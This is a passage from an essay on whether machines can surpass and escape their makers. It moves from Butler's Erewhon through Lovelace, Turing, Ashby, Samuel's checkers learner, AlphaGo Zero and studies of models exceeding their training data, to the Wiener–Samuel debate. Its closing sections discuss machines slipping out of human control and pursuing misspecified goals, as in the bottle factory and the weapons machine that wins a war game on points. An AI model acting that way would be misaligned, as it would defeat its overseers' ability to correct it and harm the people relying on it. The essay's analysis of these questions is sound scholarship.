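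### Six weeks on a desert island

The Erewhonian answers the subordination argument directly by saying that people have come to depend on the machines that serve them. He imagines every machine vanishing at once, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. He claims that humanity would die out in six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors who would be worse than monkeys within a year or two.

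Chapter 25, also in the Standard Ebooks edition, has a more careful version limited to steam. Steam power made the population grow, so taking it away would not return society to its earlier condition. It would be as if the population had suddenly doubled with no more food. The Erewhonian also points to the labour that engines already require. Stokers feed them, miners dig their coal, and merchants, train drivers and ships' crews deliver it. He wonders whether more people now tend machines than tend other people.

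This reply is an objection to the premise that a machine is doomed once it stops giving the service people expect. People can still get rid of any single machine, but they can't credibly threaten to get rid of machines in general if they couldn't survive without them. The reply is about control and doesn't show that machines have any ability, because people can depend completely on something that has none, as a desert village depends on its well.

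Butler's own examples suggest that depending on something does not make it one's master. The Erewhonian compares people's need for machines with their need for air, which does not control them. In the 1863 letter, Butler remarks that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. Yet the Victorians who depended on cattle and horses still decided which of them to slaughter.

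The desert island argument also counts too much as a machine. The Erewhonian takes away knives, levers and every "rag of clothing". Earlier, in *The Book of the Machines*, chapter 23 of the novel, he defines a machine as merely a device and includes the shell of a hen's egg. By that standard, people have always depended on machines. Stone Age hunters would have died without their spears and furs, but they were still the masters of them, so this sort of dependence can't be a sign that a servant is turning into a master. The argument about steam is better because it identifies a recent dependence and explains how it arose.

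Butler's letter ends with an even weaker argument. He says that if people cannot now destroy their machines, this proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But people can depend on a machine without obeying it. Dependence makes it very disruptive to stop the machine, but doesn't change who directs it. The driver and the signalman still decide where a locomotive goes, even if the country can't do without it.

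Dependence becomes mastery only when something exploits it. Coal miners can win higher wages from a town that has no other fuel because they want the wages and can withhold the coal until they get them. An engine also stops when it isn't fed, but not as a way of getting fuel. The Erewhonian blurs this difference when he says that machines serve only on their own terms and turn "churlish" when people break those terms. Much of the bondage he describes, such as men spending their lives tending engines, looks more like bondage to employers, who do want something and can bargain for it.

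Part of the reply still holds, because people can lose the power to choose without machines gaining it. If no mill owner can give up steam without going bankrupt, none of them is really free to stop, even though the engines make no decisions. They could still all stop together, as the Erewhonians do. After years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used, the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. People in Butler's story therefore keep the power to stop their machines, but using it leads to civil wars that nearly ruin the country.

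### Looms, oysters and emergencies

Butler also argues that machines already surpass people at particular tasks. This challenges both the premise that machines are to people what the lower animals are and the conclusion that machines cannot surpass people. His calculating engines never drop a figure, his looms never drop a stitch, and neither gets tired. The Erewhonian observes that people turn to a machine whenever they need precision.

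The Erewhonian admits that the machine's range is narrow. It is "superhuman" in its own sphere but "shows badly in a dilemma", and when something disturbs its normal working it may go from bad to worse. Descartes had predicted the same pattern, but he thought it practically impossible for a machine to become versatile. The Erewhonian replies that no creature is ready for every circumstance. An oyster can cope only with the emergencies it is likely to meet, and the same is true of people, who have accidents every day because they fail to adapt.

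If he is right, versatility is a matter of degree and can grow. His example is the steam engine, which oils itself, shows its attendants what it needs, and has a governor, a device that cuts the steam supply when the engine runs too fast. Engineers keep the improvements that help an engine cope with trouble, so engines should get better at it over time.

An engineer foresaw each of the disturbances in these examples. A governor corrects the engine's speed but does nothing about a cow on the line. Adding more such devices lengthens the list of foreseen emergencies, but Descartes argued that no such list would ever be long enough. A better answer to him would be a machine that learns. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, sketched one in about 1867 for a discussion club in Cambridge, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. When two of its wheels turned together, the machine would join them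 with a loose band, which would tighten each time this happened again. It would thus learn to associate things it had met together, without an engineer having to foresee them. Marshall thought that a very powerful machine of this kind might discover laws that people had not. His paper was not published until 1994, and Butler's treatise contains nothing like it.

The Erewhonian also argues that machines may have surpassed people overall even if people remain better at some things. Ants and bees, in his view, organise their communities better than we do, and horses are stronger and faster, yet we don't think any of them has kept pace with us overall. The same reasoning applies to Butler's own list of things machines do better. Looms and calculating engines refute the claim that machines are worse at everything, but to judge which is better overall, we need some way of deciding how much each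 ability counts.

### The clover and the bee

Two further objections are that machines have no will of their own and that they can't reproduce. Neither is a premise of the subordination argument, but both would support its claim that machines are unlikely to develop into a higher kind of life than ours.

The Erewhonian's argument about the will is that everything a person does follows from his constitution and the forces acting on him. He compares a steam engine with its driver. The engine has to go when it is on the rails with steam up. The driver chooses to stop only at stations that other people have fixed or when something blocks the line, though he can apparently stop whenever he pleases. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, and if they stopped supplying them he would stop working, just as the engine does when it runs out of coal.

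Even if this is true, it shows only that people also lack the uncaused will that the objection says machines lack, not that the engine has a will. This is enough to answer the objection, because if people became the dominant species without such a will, lacking one can't be what holds machines back. But a driver has wants that he can act on away from the engine, and the engine has no wants. The Erewhonian partly concedes this when he says that the man is conscious of his wants and the engine does not yet seem to be.

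The Erewhonian grants that two steam engines will never have young ones playing at the door of the shed. But he argues that people could be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the humble bee, now usually called the bumblebee, is part of red clover's because the clover needs it for pollination. To the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since a thimble never made a thimble, he replies that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either, but an egg that becomes a caterpillar. He considers a steam engine more like a city than a single animal, since specialised machines make each of its parts.

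This is a fair answer to Kant's remark that one watch never makes another, since no single watch has to if a workshop full of machines can make watches. But it doesn't answer his point about where the form comes from. The plan of a new clover plant is in the seed, even though a bee carries the pollen, whereas the plan of a new engine is in the engineer's drawings.

The clover example also shows that the reply does little to settle whether people control the machines. Clover would die out if bees stopped visiting it, and people could presumably end the machines in the same way, by refusing to build any more. Butler accepts this in 1863, when he writes that machines depend on us entirely for the continuation of their species. His only explanation of why people would not stop building them is that they have come to need the machines and profit by them, which repeats the reply about dependence.

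### Machines as limbs

On 29 July 1865 The Press printed Butler's second article, *Lucubratio Ebria* (Latin for something like "a drunken piece of night work"). In it Butler says a "previous correspondent" of the paper, whom he does not identify as himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living things that might triumph over mankind.

In this article, Butler describes machines as extra limbs. An early ape learned to carry a stick and later found that it could also serve as a lever. Its descendants kept adding limbs and became what he calls "machinate mammals", or mammals equipped with machines. By this account, a modern man's umbrella is one of his organs, his pocket-book holds his memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Seven years later Butler put this view into *Erewhon* as the only serious attempt to answer the treatise. The unnamed writer who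 makes this attempt loses the debate. He calls machines "extra-corporeal limbs" and says that when a man digs, the spade lengthens his forearm and his hand becomes a joint.

If the limb view is right, a better machine makes its user more capable. A weaver with a better loom weaves better, and because the loom counts as part of her, asking whether it has surpassed her makes no more sense than asking whether her hand has. The limb view is therefore incompatible with both the subordination argument and Butler's replies to it, since a person and her own arm cannot be master and servant.

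But the limb view leaves open whether the person or the machine would do better in a comparison. It counts the machine as part of the person, much as Aristotle treated the slave as part of the master, without changing how well either performs. One can still measure what the weaver does without the loom and what the loom does without her. If the cloth comes out equally well when she has left the room, we learn nothing about her skill by calling the loom her limb.

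In both versions, Butler jokes that a well-developed man's limbs will include a large box on wheels, two horses and a coachman. The coachman isn't attached to his employer and is very likely the better driver. He counts as a limb only because he does what his employer tells him, and the Erewhonian version classifies people by the number of limbs they can command. The limb view therefore depends on machines obeying, and the treatise denies that they always will. A coachman who drove wherever he liked would no longer be a limb, so the view can't reassure someone who is worried about losing control.

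If a better machine makes a more capable human, the contest is also between people with better and worse machines. In *Lucubratio Ebria* Butler says that the greatest physical differences are now between the rich and the poor, and he proposes to measure a man by the horsepower he can afford to set in motion. Butler separates ability from worth. He calls a man with a thousand horsepower "more highly organised" than a man with one, but declines to call him better, because will and honesty matter too. The author in *Erewhon* is less careful about this distinction, and compares poor men's respect for rich ones with a dog's veneration for its master.

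### What Butler meant as a joke

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in his *Preface to Second Edition* (1872) and professed great admiration for Darwin. He hinted that his target was another book, which he would not name, that showed "the specious misuse of analogy". He had already named it in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. The book was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. In the same letter he called the theory that machines are about to supplant mankind "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun, then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible.

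Butler was writing to a man he feared he had offended, so he had some reason to exaggerate. *Babbage Meets Darwin* instead assumes that the treatise represents his own thinking, because it grew out of his earlier articles. But those articles contradict each other, so they can't all represent it. The text also has many signs of satire. The Erewhonian reports the suggestion that machines will treat us as kindly as we treat our livestock, and that we have made livestock happier by eating them. At the end he shudders at the thought that his ancestors might not have been human, although he relied earlier on the possibility that people evolved from things without consciousness.

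Butler seems to have taken the limb view more seriously. He later recalled believing in it more than in the view in the first letter, and giving it less space in the novel partly because the other view was more amusing. In the 1901 preface he adds that it led him to the theory of heredity in his book *Life and Habit*, which he considered sound. *Lucubratio Ebria* opens with a confession to a late glass of whisky, but in a letter that his editor printed beside *Darwin among the Machines* in the *Note-Books*, Butler says of an article, evidently this one, that he deliberated over almost every sentence and wrote it on tea.

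Butler's joking does not make his argument bad, but his stated purpose helps show which parts to distrust. The treatise is weakest where it relies on resemblance. A stoker is like a cook and coal is like food, but it does not follow that the engine is alive or becoming so. The clover comparison is similarly weak as a prediction, though it works against the claim that a thing needing help to reproduce can't reproduce at all. The claims about calculating engines do not use analogy. The account of selection borrows Darwin's vocabulary but does not depend on his work, since it requires only that makers vary their designs and that people keep the useful ones. In the subordination argument, the description of a steam engine as a more economical horse also relies on resemblance and is weak for the same reason.

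### Improvement without limit

The Erewhonian says that he fears no existing machine but is alarmed by how fast machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and that machines have made their great strides in the last thousand, and he asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million. He is extending the trend over a period twenty thousand times as long as the one in which he observed it. In chapter 24 he adds that there "seem no limits" to what accumulated improvements can achieve.

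The steam engine is poor evidence for this. Physicists in Butler's day already knew that a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c is the temperature at which the engine gives off its waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 180 °C (453 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the limit is about 31 per cent. Selection can bring an engine closer to that limit but not past it. Hotter steam raises the limit, though never to 100 per cent, and it requires stronger boilers, which cost more and have limits of their own.

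Selection also improves only what people select for. Watches became smaller because people wanted to carry them, but centuries of improvement did not give them the ability to do sums. To predict that machines will become generally capable, Butler would have to show that people want general capability and will pay for it, or that it comes as a side effect of something else they want. He does say that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply. That is a reason to expect better looms, but it is a reason to expect machines with judgement only if judgement is worth enough to buyers and someone knows how to build it.

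However, Butler claims more here than he needs. The subordination argument covers all future machines, so a single kind of machine that surpassed us in the relevant abilities would refute it, even if that machine never improved again. Every design may have a limit, but the argument succeeds only if that limit is always below human ability. That people select machines for their usefulness is no reason to think it is.

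## Whether a program can exceed the people it comes from

People improved Butler's engines by choosing between designs, and a lucky design could turn out better than its maker expected. A computer program seems to leave less room for luck, because a programmer writes down the steps it will take. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, expressed a similar doubt in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), twenty years before Butler's letter. She added the notes to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never built.

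Lovelace cautions against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers in Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis but can't anticipate one. In Note A, though, she supposes that the engine might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could work with.

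Her remark about orders can mean that the engine does only what someone has told it to do, or that it can do only what the person giving the orders could do. The subordination argument depends on the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Suppose someone knows that a number is prime if nothing smaller except 1 divides it, and wants to know whether a certain twelve-digit number is prime. The check may take up to a million divisions. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take nearly six years, and the person would surely make mistakes. A computer following the same person's orders can finish in less than a second.

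A defender can reply that the program is only faster, and that the person understood the method from the start. A better counterexample would be a program that is good at something its programmer does badly.

### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing answers a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replies that machines surprise him often, usually because he has not worked out carefully enough what they will do. He suspects that the objection rests on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, and a programmer can similarly know a program's rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

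Programs can surprise the people who write them, so what a program produces need not already have been in the programmer's head. Surprise doesn't show much about ability, though, since a program with a bug is surprising too. Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from some creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine.

Turing's reply about learning is stronger. He suggests writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine, though he might still predict some of its behaviour. This means that nobody can work out what the machine can do from a list of what the teacher knows, but it does not show that the machine has learned to do anything well. Turing also compares a machine to a pile of nuclear fuel.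 In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. In 1950 he could only ask whether a machine could respond to an idea in the same way.

### Random trials and something to select them

In a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied self-regulating machines, proposed a way for a machine to gain ability that its programmer did not put in. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints several of his papers, Ashby argued that a machine can show more design than its designer gave it if he makes it able to use information from its own experience. For example, it can vary its play at random and keep the variations that win. The machine's real designer is then the person together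 with the environment. This is consistent with Descartes's principle about total causes, because the person was only part of the cause.

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby answers a critic who says that a device can do no more than its designer can. He suggests that medieval engineers must often have argued that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in. They were right about levers and pulleys, but a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his muscles only have to move the coal and burning it supplies the rest of the energy.

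Ashby thinks that something similar is possible with intelligence, which he regards as the power to select. Selecting the right possibility is harder than producing it, since a child's doodles or the collisions of air molecules will eventually spell out any equation. He gives the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two. Deciding between them is a choice of one bit (a bit halves the number of options). That small selection leads to a much larger one when his secretary finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits.

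The secretary can do this only because somebody compiled the directory, so the extra selection always has to come from somewhere. In chess it comes from the rules, which determine who has won. A designer who can't find a winning move can still recognise checkmate, which is why he can build a player better than himself. If nobody can recognise a good answer, the machine has nothing to select by.

Random trials are also slow. Ashby's example of an equation has 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 letters and signs. A machine that tested a billion combinations a second would need nearly 390,000 years to try them all. Ashby's own demonstration machine, the Homeostat, had only about 300,000 settings, so it could find a stable setting by trial and error, and he did not know beforehand which one it would find. For a problem as large as chess, a machine needs feedback along the way about whether it is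 getting closer.

### Machines that build machines

A related belief is that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann thinks this is true of simple machines but false of sufficiently complicated ones. He imagines a reservoir full of floating parts. One device, A, builds whatever an instruction describes. Another, B, copies instructions. A control mechanism, C, makes A build the new machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes A, B and C together, they produce another machine of the same kind with its own copy of the instruction.

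The instruction can also describe another device, F, in which case the machine builds both itself and F. A random change in the part that describes F makes the machine build something different in place of F but leaves it able to reproduce, so changes can accumulate over generations. According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, von Neumann wanted this capacity for inherited variation because even crystals can replicate in a trivial way.

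Von Neumann sees nothing mysterious in a machine producing something larger than itself, because a more complex product needs a longer instruction. If a person wrote the instruction, that person supplied the extra complexity. If a random change produced it, something still has to remove the bad changes, as in Ashby's argument. Von Neumann does not measure where the threshold lies, and he says that a rigorous concept of "complication" has yet to be formed. His construction removes one reason for thinking that products must be simpler than their makers, but it does not show whether they can be more skilful.

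### A checkers program that learned

Arthur Samuel gave a real example in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program for the IBM 704 computer played checkers, or draughts, and improved with practice.

The program looks at least three moves ahead in the opening, and further when captures are possible. It gives each position it reaches a score, which is a weighted sum:

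score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each *w* is the program's weight for that feature. The program then works backwards to a best move, assuming that it will always choose the branch with the highest score and its opponent the branch with the lowest.

Samuel did not know the right weights, or even whether some of them should be positive or negative. The program finds them by comparing the score it gave a position directly with the score it gets from looking ahead a move later. If the direct score was +4 and looking ahead gives +9, the direct score was probably too low, so the features that counted in the program's favour should get more weight and those that counted against it less. The program records how often each feature pointed in the right direction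 and uses this to set the weights. A feature that repeatedly ranks last goes to the bottom of a reserve list of 22, and the feature at the top of the list replaces it.

For practice, the program plays both sides. One player, Alpha, adjusts its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, keeps the same weights throughout. When Alpha wins, Beta receives Alpha's weights. After Alpha has lost about three times, the program sets Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it out of what is probably a dead end.

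Over the first 28 games, Alpha learned erratically but went from playing extremely poorly to being what Samuel reports as "a better-than-average player". Fairly good amateurs who played it during this period found it tricky but beatable. Samuel then made the adjustments more cautious, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

Samuel claims that a computer can learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. His detailed results are games between Alpha and Beta, two versions of the program, and the opinions of other players, so it is hard to tell how large the program's advantage over him was. The program also had odd weaknesses, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, its well-known 1962 win against a human player, Robert Nealey, gave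 people the false impression that checkers was a solved game. But Samuel says in the 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still couldn't outplay masters.

But the program only had to outplay Samuel. He gave it the rules, the aim and a list of features, which he calls redundant and incomplete. He was tempted to add standard openings but did not. He could not define some of the concepts that experts use, and he had found some of the features more or less by accident. He did not tell the program how much each feature matters. It learned that by playing, from the consequences of the rules.

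### Go without human games

A defender might say that Samuel's list of features still contained human knowledge of checkers. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that had no such list and did not learn from human games. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves.

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game against itself, the program adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. This is Samuel's method of correcting a quick judgement by a slower one, on a far larger scale. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version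 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the network that had learned from its own games was the better player. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that learning from self-play also worked in chess, where the program AlphaZero far surpassed earlier engines such as Stockfish.

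Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. Medicine and diplomacy lack these advantages. Still, no one at DeepMind could have played Go at that level, and the program learned to do so without studying human games.

### Copying many people at once

A newer form of the objection is that language models cannot do better than the people they imitate, since they start by learning to predict text that people wrote.

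Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models on game records from a collection of about a billion games on the website Lichess, leaving out every player rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The training data included no board positions, rules or player ratings, and the models learned only to predict the next character in a record. Each model's rating came from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and a model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

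The results depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most probable one. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

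At a temperature of 1, the objection is actually a theorem. Suppose that *k* players contribute equally to the data, that player *i* would score *R*ᵢ on average, and that the model has learned to copy the mixture perfectly. Its average score is then

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

and an average cannot be higher than its largest member. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting a model needs a lower temperature to beat the best player. Lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote. Weak players make different blunders, but they often agree on the good move, so the model that always plays the most popular move leaves most of the blunders out. Even a single player is enough, if he makes his mistakes at random. A model of him that always chose his most likely move would be a version of him that never slipped.

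Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because a 1500 player is not simply a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, although a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who does. In positions common enough to compare, they found that players' choices varied less in the data with the higher cut-offs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They also deny that the effect shows a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise. The models only got rid of errors, and a rating of 1500 is still below that of the weakest Stockfish level they played against.

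### Three advisers

A majority vote can be right more often than any of the voters when their errors are independent. If three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such advisers, it would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

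Now suppose that all three learned from the same book and are right or wrong together. The majority is then right 70 per cent of the time, no better than any one of them alone. If they share the book's answer on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time.

When advisers share some of their errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than each adviser alone. Suppose that each pair among three advisers is wrong together on 15 per cent of the questions, while the third adviser is right. Each adviser belongs to two pairs, so each is right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong on 45 per cent of the questions. A model that learned from people who share a misconception would have the same problem, and adding more people with that misconception would not help.

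*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for other ways a model can exceed its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who wrote about it, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on their writing. In one experiment, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model still answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly, because about 20 experts gave the same right answer to a question while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

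The researchers had made those errors independent, and they acknowledge that in reality non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because experts then outnumber non-experts among those writing on their subject. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than most people to comment on a point of law. This probably holds for contract law, but I am less sure about nutrition, since nearly everyone comments on it.

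A model can also combine what different people know. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country the town is in, the model may be able to name her country of birth, which neither expert knew. This goes beyond removing errors. Abreu and colleagues report that their experiments supported the conditions they had proposed for all these effects. The facts were artificial and the model was small, so the experiments show how a model can exceed its sources but not how often large models do.

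Imitation is only part of how current language models get their abilities. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, the stage at which developers can reward a model for right answers. Checking the answers then serves the same purpose as winning did for Samuel's program. A model that tries many solutions and learns from those that pass must sometimes find a good one, but nobody needs to have written it down before. For questions that no one can check reliably, such as whether a piece of advice is wise, developers have to rely on people's preferences, which reintroduces people's shared errors.

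### What is left of Lovelace's objection

Someone could still argue that Samuel was able to do everything his program did, because he could have worked through its instructions with pencil and paper. The times he gives imply that the computer needed about 12 milliseconds to find, make and score a move, so it could consider perhaps 2,500 positions in the 30 seconds it usually took per turn. If each position took him five minutes, Samuel would have needed around 200 hours per turn. He would have played as well as the program, but only by ignoring his own judgement about checkers and following its instructions, which a patient person who had never understood the game could also do.

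So the claim that a program can do only what its programmer could do is false, unless it is read so loosely that it is no longer about the programmer's skill. It is still true that a program does only what someone told it to do, if that includes being told how to learn. Samuel told his program how to change its weights, but he couldn't have told it which weights to end up with because he didn't know them.

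The argument holds only as a claim about control, and a machine can be much better than the person who controls it. An article from February 1950, republished by Scientific American as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, described a hypothetical chess machine that might defeat the designer of its program. The designer could still weaken its play to avoid losing.

The programmer's control is also rather limited. Samuel, who later disputed Norbert Wiener's warnings about learning machines, had to tell his checkers program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. With the sign reversed, the program would still have followed its instructions exactly, but he notes that it would have tried to lose its pieces and become better at losing them with practice.

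## Obedience as something to be designed, from Wiener to "tool AI"

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He published his warnings about learning machines, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in *Science* in May 1960, and Samuel replied there in September. Wiener (1960) attacks a popular belief that resembles Lovelace's objection. People who hold it say that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and conclude that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does. Wiener says many people had dismissed Samuel Butler's predictions on these grounds.

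Even if machines could do nothing original, it would not follow that people can always control them. A boulder rolling downhill does nothing original, but the person who pushed it can't change its course halfway. Wiener also thinks machines can be original, and he cites checkers programs, such as Samuel's, that learned to beat their programmers. He infers that such programs escape "the completely effective control" of the people who made them. That is true only in a weak sense, since Samuel could stop his program whenever he liked, and losing to it did him no harm.

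Wiener's argument about time is better. He grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but says this may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task. A driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall even if the brakes work. Similarly, if an office program places ten orders a second and its supervisor checks it every five minutes, it places 3,000 orders between checks.

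Wiener compares the supervisor's position with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can switch it off on any day, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him.

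### The clever slave

Wiener also compares machines with slaves. He thinks slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions. He expects the catastrophe that Butler foresaw to come nearer as machines operate at a higher level.

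Aristotle saw no threat in leaving a household to a slave steward, but Wiener argued that a master who leaves all decisions to someone cleverer may be in charge only in name.

The Greek slave knew more than his master, but he also had his own wishes, presumably including a wish to be free. A machine might have the knowledge without the wishes, but knowledge alone still gives some control. A driver who understands nothing about engines can refuse a repair, but he has no way of telling when he should, so he usually pays for whatever the mechanic recommends. In practice the mechanic decides what happens to the car, even if all he wants is to fix it.

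Whether intelligence conflicts with subservience depends on what subservience means. If it means doing exactly what the owner says, the two do conflict, and the guide dog that would not step in front of a turning car was a bad servant. If it means doing what the owner wants, intelligence helps, because the servant has to work out what that is. A servant could also use its own judgement about nearly everything and still stop whenever its owner told it to. Wiener's argument doesn't rule out such a servant, but he gives a good reason to think that it won't appear automatically as machines become more intelligent, so someone would have to design it.

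Wiener had put the point more cautiously in 1949. Vice quotes him as writing that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". An independent machine may never defy anyone, but its owners can no longer assume that it can't.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. What look like a machine's intentions are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones, which the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, Samuel says, one must believe in magic or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. (The author of the treatise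 in *Erewhon* had cheerfully chosen the second option when he compared a steam engine with its driver.)

The man who had written the best-known learning program gave a reassuring reply. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world.

Samuel's claim that a machine's aims come from people is plausible, at least for the machines of 1960, but it does not answer Wiener's warning that those aims may have consequences people don't want. The bottle factory's aim came from its owner, who specified high production in advance, and the factory followed his instructions until he was ruined. This requires no magic, malfunction or will in the machine.

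Wiener takes several of his examples from folklore, where magic tends to grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener concludes that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had already made a similar point in an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which its editor rejected. According to Freethink, he wrote that machines would do what people ask for and not what they ought to ask for.

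Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them. It would have to practise on a war game in which somebody had defined victory. If that definition differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Samuel could correctly say that the intention to win on points came from the programmer, but that would not prevent the destruction.

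Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions is also broad. Suppose a delivery firm tells a program to reduce costs, and the program works out that the firm should visit remote villages only once a fortnight. On Samuel's account this is still the firm's intention, since it follows from an aim the firm supplied. But nobody at the firm had it, and the managers might reject it if they saw it. If "the programmer's intentions" include ones the programmer would disown, a machine can have no others and still not do what people want.

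In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener discusses the game that the Devil plays against God for human souls in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. In orthodox Jewish and Christian doctrine, God created the Devil, so all the Devil's power to act would seem to come from God. Yet Wiener argues that, unless one insists on strict omnipotence, the contest is real and God could lose it. He then asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. Samuel's program had already shown that this was possible in checkers. The Devil is an imperfect example, because he has a will and Samuel denied that machines have one, but the example does show that a creature can owe all its powers to its maker without using them for its maker's ends.

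Samuel did not change his mind. In comments he sent a colleague in March 1981 on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). In the earlier paper, Wiener had said that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel thought this was still valid. He accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

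Wiener's and Samuel's positions are closer than Samuel's tone suggests. A man who programs a bottle factory to produce as much as possible has built his own stupidity into the machine, and both could agree that the fault is human. They disagree about how much damage human faults can do once a fast machine acts on them. That depends on the machine and the task, so neither could settle it by general reasoning about wills.

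In the earlier paper, Wiener had been calm partly because he thought that computers were far less complex than brains. Samuel points out that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap, and he expects computers to take over many tasks that Wiener thought were beyond them. Samuel was the leading defender of the view that machines only carry out human intentions, and he thought that they would keep improving but still have no will of their own. He did not infer from that view that they would remain worse than people at human tasks.

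### Good's proviso

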